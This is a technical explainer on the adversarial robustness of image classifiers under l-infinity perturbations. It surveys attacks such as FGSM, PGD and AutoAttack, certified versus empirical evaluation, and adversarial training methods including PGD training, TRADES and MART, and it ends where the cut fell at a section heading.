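# Training neural networks to resist l-infinity bounded iterative attacks: empirical defences, certified defences and their limits

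## What it means for a network to be robust in the l-infinity norm

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers and focuses on attacks that may change every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than a small fixed amount. The size of such a change is its l-infinity norm, the largest absolute change in any single coordinate of the input. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no resistance to these attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, but 0% when an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

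Some researchers train networks on attacked images and then count how many test images the networks still classify correctly under the strongest attacks available. Others train networks so that a computer can prove, image by image, that no permitted change alters the answer. The gap between their results is hard to understand without the definitions both groups share.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

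A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a network receives it as a list x of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, with consecutive levels 1/255 apart.

From x the network f computes ten raw scores z_1, ..., z_10, one for each class (airplane, cat, truck and so on). These scores are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the logit of the true class y minus the highest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Training needs a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

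L(f(x), y) = −log p_y, where p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Here p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. If the network predicts the wrong class, that class has at least as much probability as the true one, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images but does not constrain the network's output at nearby points. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a tiny change to an image can change a deep network's prediction, contrary to a long-held assumption. For each image, they chose a wrong class and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that made the network output that class while keeping all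 pixel values between 0 and 1. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied, with changes that a viewer could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on entirely separate images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

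### The attacker and the perturbation ball

Szegedy and colleagues measured changes by Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm came in with Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who had a simple argument for it. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every value moves by less than that. For a change δ, the norm is max_i |δ_i|. If the attacker has a radius ε (epsilon), the permitted inputs form the perturbation ball

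B(x) = { x' : |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

The l-infinity ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original image. The attacker may change all 3,072 coordinates at once, each by up to ε in either direction, provided that the result is still a valid image.

The radius is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. In the standard setting, the attacker tries to cause any wrong prediction (a targeted attacker wants one particular wrong class). The attacker is also white-box, meaning that they know everything about the network, including its weights. Carlini and colleagues base the white-box assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle from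 cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much it matters whether the attacker has the network's weights. Its CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, was 50.0% accurate against a seven-step iterative attack computed from the network's own weights. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy and the resulting images were given to the original network. With an ordinarily trained version as the source, it was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% on unchanged images. An evaluation that denied the attacker the weights would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by as much as 36 points.

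### Why 8/255 and 2/255

The radius of 8/255 is a convention, and the reasoning behind it is loose. The image should keep its true label everywhere in the ball, because otherwise a network could be marked wrong for a correct answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust networks, takes its radii from earlier literature on the assumption that they meet this condition, and uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, is unlikely to be too large in this way.

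*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured l-infinity distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. The closest two training images are 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images are 0.220 apart. Two balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) can meet only if their centres lie within about 0.063 of each other, so none of the balls around these images overlap across classes. The paper also proves that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius r. The measured images therefore do not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness at 8/255. However, the proof assumes that one already knows where every image of every class lies, and it does not show how to learn such a classifier from examples. A person also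 might not see the same object throughout a ball, even if the balls do not overlap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found attacked images that no longer fit their labels.

A bound of 8/255 became standard partly through precedent. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 8 levels in 2017. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) described 8/255 as the amount that empirical work typically considers. *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, still uses it because, it says, all previous works did, but drops to 3/255 for grey-scale tissue images, where larger changes might alter the true label.

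The smaller radius of 2/255 is used mainly in the literature on proofs, and the results of Wong and colleagues suggest this is because proof methods achieve much more there than at 8/255. Their best single network was proven to classify 53.9% of test images correctly at 2/255, but only 21.8% at 8/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) tested at both radii, and most later work on certified networks has done the same. Readers can infer little about a network's percentage at one radius from its percentage at the other.

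### Local robustness and the worst-case loss

A network is locally robust at an image x with true label y if it assigns the label y to every x' in B(x). Equivalently, the margin between the true logit and every other logit must be positive throughout the ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem as finding the smallest such margin in the ball and checking its sign.

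The same idea in terms of the loss gives the worst-case loss,

max over x' in B(x) of L(f(x'), y).

If this number is below 0.69, no point in the ball can produce a wrong prediction, by the argument about p_y above. The converse fails. With ten classes, a network may be right everywhere in the ball while giving the true class a probability of only 0.2, which makes the loss about 1.6. The worst-case loss is therefore a stand-in for the margin, but one that training can reduce step by step. Mądry and colleagues define robust training as the search for weights θ that solve

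min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in B(x) of L(f_θ(x'), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

The inner maximum is the difficult part. A few thousand random samples are enough to estimate an average, but they reveal almost nothing about a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, a failure that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching. Computing the maximum exactly is also infeasible for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer neural networks, so the running time of every known exact method can become impractically long as the problem grows.

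### The linear case

For a linear classifier the maximum has a simple formula, and working it out shows how many invisible changes add up to a visible one. Take two classes and a single score s(x) = w·x + b, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A change δ shifts the score by

w·δ = Σ_i w_i δ_i.

No term can exceed ε|w_i| in size. The attacker reaches that limit in every term at once by moving each coordinate by ε, in the direction of the sign of w_i to raise the score or in the opposite direction to lower it. The worst shift is therefore ε Σ_i |w_i|.

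With 3,072 inputs and an average |w_i| of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. Multiplying this by 8/255 gives a maximum shift in the score of about 0.96. That is enough to change the class of an image with a score of 0.9, although no pixel value moves by more than 8 levels. At 2/255 the maximum shift is about 0.24, which is too small to change that image's class.

Random noise is a poor test of robustness because the contributions from different coordinates mostly cancel. Suppose each coordinate still moves by 8 levels, but a coin toss decides the direction. If all the weights have the same size, the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the worst case.

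Goodfellow and colleagues stress how the effect depends on dimension. At a fixed average weight, the worst shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the l-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier of exactly this kind, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on clean digits and 99% after the worst change of radius 0.25 (a large radius, but these digits are nearly pure black and white and remain readable). Its worst-case loss also has a closed form. With labels y = +1 and y = −1 it is

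log(1 + exp(ε Σ_i |w_i| − y·s(x))),

so the classifier is robust at x exactly when y·s(x), its lead in the right direction, exceeds ε Σ_i |w_i|.

Their further claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly, is one explanation among several. Salvatore and colleagues, who still call the origin of the phenomenon mysterious, propose a geometric one. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class spread over roughly 20. On their account, every image is therefore close to some region of every wrong class. Whatever the cause, the formula does not carry over to deep networks, because their effective weights differ from one point of the ball to the next. One can only search the ball or bound the network's output over it.

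### What a measured accuracy can and cannot establish

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly. Its true robust accuracy is the share at which it is locally robust. This can never be higher than clean accuracy, since the unchanged image is itself a point in the ball, and for large networks nobody can compute it. Two measurable quantities enclose it:

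certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

Searching for misclassified inputs gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for one in the ball around an image by increasing the loss in many small steps. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. Gowal and colleagues, for example, attacked a small network on an image of a handwritten eight at radius 0.1, using 200 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst input they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found an input that it classified as a two.

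The lower end comes from proof. A verifier, a program that analyses the whole ball at once, computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust at that image, and no attack within the radius can succeed. If it is negative, the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose.

The gap between the two ends depends heavily on training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, ran attacks and a verifier on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows two of the training methods they tested. PGD training uses attacked images, and MTL-IBP mixes the loss on attacked images with a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

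| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy is between 35.41% and 36.02%, which is exact for practical purposes. For the PGD network at the same radius, it is between roughly 0% and 35.93%. The lower bound is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each, and it reflects the difficulty of the proof more than any known weakness of the network. The MTL-IBP network's range is much narrower, but its accuracy on unchanged images is 24 percentage points lower than the PGD network's.

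For a given network, a stronger attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better verifier can only raise the lower bound. Papers use the word "robust" for both bounds. Salvatore and colleagues report as robust accuracy the share of images that survive AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and state that this is an upper bound. Wong and colleagues report a "robust error" of 46.1% at 2/255, which is a proven upper limit on the error rate under any attack within that bound, so it corresponds to a certified accuracy of 53.9%.

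## How iterative attacks work, from FGSM to AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy is only as reliable as the search for adversarial examples used to measure it. Most standard attacks search the perturbation ball using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value increases. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

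### FGSM: one step of full length

Write g for the gradient at the original image x. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly L(f(x), y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i. This is the linear classifier again with g in the place of the weights, so the best change within the radius again moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of a sign:

x' = x + ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It only approximates the worst case for deep networks, but the approximation is usually good enough to fool ordinary ones. At radius 0.25, FGSM made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. It also made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.1, measured after the colour values were rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

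FGSM's weakness is that g describes the slope only at x. For example, suppose the loss rises by d(0.04 − d) when a single coordinate moves by d, and the radius is 0.03. The slope is 0.04 − 2d, which is positive at d = 0, so FGSM moves the coordinate all the way to 0.03 and gains 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. This overshoots the peak at d = 0.02, where the gain is 0.0004.

### BIM and PGD: many small steps

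The obvious repair is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x^0 = x, x^(t+1) = Clip( x^t + α · sign(∇L(f(x^t), y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any coordinate outside the ball or the valid colour range to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one brightness level per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε measured in brightness levels. For ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than a coordinate needs to reach the edge of the ball. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, BIM fooled an ordinary network more often than FGSM did at every radius below 48 levels.

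Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point in the ball. Projection moves a point to the nearest point in the permitted set, and Clip does this for a cube. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The update still uses the gradient's sign because this gives the steepest climb when the l-infinity norm limits the step. It also makes the step length independent of the gradient's size.

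In the one-coordinate example, the outcome depends on the step size and the number of steps. All runs below start at d = 0 for simplicity.

| Attack | Path of d | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0 → 0.01 → 0.02, then stops | 0.0004 |
| PGD, steps of 0.015 | 0 → 0.015 → 0.03 → 0.015 → ... | 0.000375 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.001 | 0 → 0.001 → ... → 0.01 | 0.0003 |

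With steps of 0.01, PGD lands on the peak and stays there, because the slope and its sign are both zero. With steps of 0.015, it keeps jumping back and forth across the peak. With steps of 0.001, it would need twenty steps to reach the peak, so ten are too few.

PGD can also stop at a peak of the loss that isn't the highest, so testers run it several times from random starting points. Suppose the loss had a second, higher peak at d = −0.025, with a dip between the two. From d = 0, PGD would climb to the lower peak at 0.02 and stay there, but from d = −0.02 it would reach the higher one. Testers count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

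Mądry and colleagues measured how the numbers of steps and starts affect the accuracy of their attack-trained networks. Their CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against FGSM at 8/255, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Their digit network, attacked at radius 0.3, was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps from one start. Raising the step count to 100 reduced this to 91.8%, while using 20 starts of 40 steps reduced it to 90.4%. Using 20 starts of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3% and required 2,000 gradients per image.

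They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient would find much better maxima than PGD. They did not prove this, and their experiments used their own networks and mostly one loss function. On other networks, the choice of loss turned out to matter a great deal.

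### Which loss the attack should climb

The default is cross-entropy. With p_i for the probability that the network assigns to class i, its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

When the probability of the correct class, p_y, is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and so is the whole expression. A sign step can still use a tiny gradient, but not one that the computer has rounded to zero. With two classes and a logit margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10^−9. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers that probability to about 10^−87. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move from its starting point.

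*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD barely worked on it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already argued for working on the logits directly. They compared seven objectives in a search for the smallest Euclidean change that would turn a digit into a chosen wrong class. With random target classes and one way of keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy needed an average change of 4.35, against 3.47 for an objective built on the difference between logits. For an attacker who accepts any wrong class, that objective becomes the negative of the margin:

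CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y.

Unlike cross-entropy, it does not flatten out when the network is confident. It does still grow and shrink with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein removed the scale by dividing by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. With a true logit of 8 and rivals at 6 and 2, CW is −2 and this difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes CW to −20 and leaves DLR alone. If the third logit were 5 instead of 2, DLR would fall to about −0.67, so the attack favours points where one rival comes close to the true class and the rest stay behind.

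Croce and Hein tested these losses on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The best general setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. CW and DLR were nearly equal on average, but on individual networks CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

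Anyone testing with PGD has to choose a step size, a step count, a number of starts and a loss, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings.

AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 100 steps from a single start. Auto-PGD adds momentum to PGD: each move is 0.75 times the new projected step plus 0.25 times the previous move. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, and can only shrink. In a 100-step run, the algorithm reviews progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the last review left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Under this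 rule, the run in the table that bounced between 0.015 and 0.03 would restart from 0.015 with steps of 0.0075. Without momentum, it would reach 0.0225, where the gain is about 0.000394. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR.

The next attack is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, run once for each of nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. An untargeted margin loss pushes the input only towards the wrong class that currently scores highest, but another class may be easier to reach. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeting lowered the measured accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points.

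The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), asks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whatever the radius. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the network as linear around the current point. The l-infinity distance from there to the boundary with class t is then

|z_t − z_y| / Σ_i |∂(z_t − z_y)/∂x_i|.

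For the linear classifier of the previous section, with a score of 0.9 and absolute weights summing to 30.72, this gives exactly 0.0293, or about 7.5 brightness levels. For a deep network the estimate is only approximate, so FAB repeats the calculation. At each step it projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, slightly overshooting. Including the original image's projection keeps the search near that image. Once the point has crossed into another class, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back toward the original image and continues from there, so later crossings tend to be closer to the original. AutoAttack counts a success if the final distance is within ε. FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect it because the scaling factor cancels in the fraction.

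Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the last of the four, uses only the network's scores, not its gradients. It starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifting each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries.

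Square Attack therefore tries only corners of the ball, except where values are cut off at black or white. In the one-coordinate example, it would test ±0.03 and miss the peak at 0.02. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose corners because successful l-infinity attacks usually shift nearly every value by the full radius, and squares because the filters in convolutional networks are square. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 tries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. It can also rival attacks that use gradients. With 50 restarts, it brought the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network down to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% that the best white-box attack had reached.

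AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. In a small example on the RobustBench project page by Croce and colleagues, the network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy changed the prediction on 19 of these, and Auto-PGD with DLR changed one more, which left 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 images had given 58%.

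AutoAttack combines such different attacks because each can fail badly on some networks. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 networks and recorded the largest gap between each attack and the best of the four. It was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

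Networks that use randomness when classifying need a modified version of AutoAttack. It averages 20 gradients at each point and drops FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can undo them. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used this version on a network with random internal starting states and measured 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The highest RobustBench entry at that radius has 73.71%, but Habibi and colleagues warn that the two protocols do not match.

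### How RobustBench uses it

*RobustBench* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The maintainers of *RobustBench* run the attack themselves instead of relying on submitted scores. An entry needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained network.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of network because their designs often hinder attacks without removing the adversarial inputs. The first kind has gradients with respect to the input that are generally zero, for example because the network rounds the input to a few coarse values. Such rounding disables three of AutoAttack's four parts and leaves only the gradient-free attack, a type that is usually weaker. The second kind has random components, so the same image may be classified differently on different runs. This changes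 even the definition of robust accuracy, and the noise makes standard attacks much less effective. The third kind solves an optimisation problem for every input, and computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues grant that randomness can bring real robustness, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

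Even for permitted networks, designers can tune a defence to a fixed test, deliberately or not. *RobustBench* therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which testers build for one particular defence, and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack score. An extra attack lowered the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 entry of 2021 only from 66.58% to 66.56%. For a network by Xiao and colleagues, however, accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one. Square Attack, which has the least information about the network, had done far better than the attacks with full access, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points.

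## Adversarial training with iterative attacks

Adversarial training uses the attacks that test a network to generate images to train it on. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form. Their min-max objective, introduced earlier, is to find the weights θ with the lowest average worst-case loss. They approximate the inner maximum with PGD and use stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, for the outer minimum. Earlier work used a single FGSM step for the inner maximum, which takes much less computation but can leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

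### One training step

A single update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation ball.
3. Run PGD from there against the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a radius of 8.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
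5. Move the weights a short way against that gradient, then discard the attacked images.

Each training step first changes the pixels to raise the loss with the weights fixed, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. An attacked image is of little use later, because it was tailored to weights that have since changed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from only one starting point per image on each pass through the training set, since the next pass would use a new random start.

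### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one

The weights affect the worst-case loss in two ways. They determine the loss at each point of the ball, and they also determine which point is the worst. Step 4 ignores the second effect. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one image. If the loss is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and exactly one point x* of the ball attains the maximum, then

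∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(f_θ(x*), y).

So the trainer can find the worst point, treat it as an ordinary training image and still follow the gradient of the worst-case loss.

Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions. Their loss has kinks where a unit switches on or off, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and the attacker can choose only between change A, with loss 1 + θ, and change B, with loss 2 − θ. At θ = 0, the worst case is B, with a loss of 2, so training should raise θ. If the attack finds only A, training lowers θ instead, say to −0.1. This reduces the loss at A from 1 to 0.9 but raises the worst-case loss from 2 to 2.1.

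Mądry and colleagues answer that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the point found by PGD is the maximum. This guarantees progress against the attack PGD found, but not against the strongest attack.

Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if two changes tie for the highest loss. At θ = 0.5, changes A and B both have a loss of 1.5, and lowering θ in response to A raises the loss for B. This example shows that the maximum has to be unique for its gradient to guarantee a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, although Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that any maximum will do. Near-ties are probably common in practice, since their repeated PGD runs ended at many distant points with very similar losses. The case for the method is therefore mostly empirical. The loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily during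 training, and the finished networks also withstood attacks with more steps than those used in training.

### The original results and the role of network size

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
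|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the share of test images on which the networks resisted attack from almost none to nearly half. It lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for the narrow network and 7.9 for the wide one.

Results on handwritten digits were much better. Mądry and colleagues trained a network at radius 0.3, with 40 attack steps per update, and it had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The robust network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter applies a threshold to each pixel. The function max(0, x − 0.5), for example, gives 0 for a black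 pixel even after an attacker has raised it to 0.3. Because digits are nearly pure black and white, thresholds can remove much of the attack while leaving the digit mostly intact. Colour photographs cannot be filtered this way. Even for digits, the thresholds were not enough on their own. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

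Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness takes a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. A robust classifier has to separate the cubes around data points rather than just the points themselves, which can require a more complicated boundary. Their smallest digit networks could learn to classify clean digits, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.1 points. They expected still larger networks to do better, and later work on model size and training data tested that prediction.

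### What the attack steps cost

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so ten attack steps per update mean eleven pairs of passes instead of one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a typical schedule of ten attack steps, batches of 128 and 100 epochs. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that makes about 39,100 updates, which need about 430,000 pairs of passes instead of the 39,100 in ordinary training. More hardware helps only partly, because a computer can attack many images at once but must take the steps for each image in order.

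### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD training uses only attacked images, so it has no setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one with a method called TRADES. They start from the fact that a network can fail on an image under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the image before any attack, or it may classify the image correctly but misclassify some other point in the ball. No image falls into both groups, so

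robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The wide PGD-trained network above has a clean error of 12.7% and an error under attack of 54.2%. Its boundary error is therefore at least 41.5%, so most of its errors under attack are on images that it classifies correctly without the perturbation.

For a correctly classified image, "some point in the ball has the wrong label" means the same as "some point in the ball has a different label from the image itself". The boundary error is therefore at most the share of images whose prediction changes anywhere in the ball, and measuring that share doesn't require the true label. Both error counts jump between 0 and 1 and have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace each with a smooth loss. In the form that *SORA* gives for CIFAR-10, the training loss is

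L(f(x), y) + β · max over x' in B(x) of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network assigns at x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i(x) log( p_i(x) / p_i(x') ), measures how much the probabilities at x' differ from those at x, and is zero when they are the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-part loss of this kind bounds the robust error for two-class problems, but they call the extension to more classes heuristic.

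The attack inside TRADES is PGD with the KL divergence as its loss. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at x, where its gradient is also zero, so the attack has to start from x plus a little random noise.

A two-class example shows the effect of β. One network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, and another gives it 0.7 and 0.6.

| True-class probability, clean → attacked | PGD training loss | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
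|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The two networks have the same PGD training loss, because that loss is computed only on the attacked image. The TRADES loss with β = 1 is lower for the network that is more confident on the clean image, but with β = 6 it is much lower for the network whose predictions change less under attack.

Zhang and colleagues measured the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.031. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by much less, to 50.64%, and reduced clean accuracy by more, to 81.72%. On digits at radius 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point over the whole range of β.

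With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD and 84.92% on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.04% and 87.30% in the same comparison. With β = 1, TRADES beat it on both measures, with 49.14% and 88.64%, so its advantage didn't come only from giving up clean accuracy. Stronger attacks have since reduced the accuracies under attack.

### MART: more weight on doubtful images

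MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly and adds a KL term like that of TRADES, but multiplies this term by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network assigns to the true class on the clean image. An image with a true-class probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.7. The loss therefore penalises unstable predictions mainly on images that the network gets wrong or barely gets right.

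### The argument that robustness must cost clean accuracy

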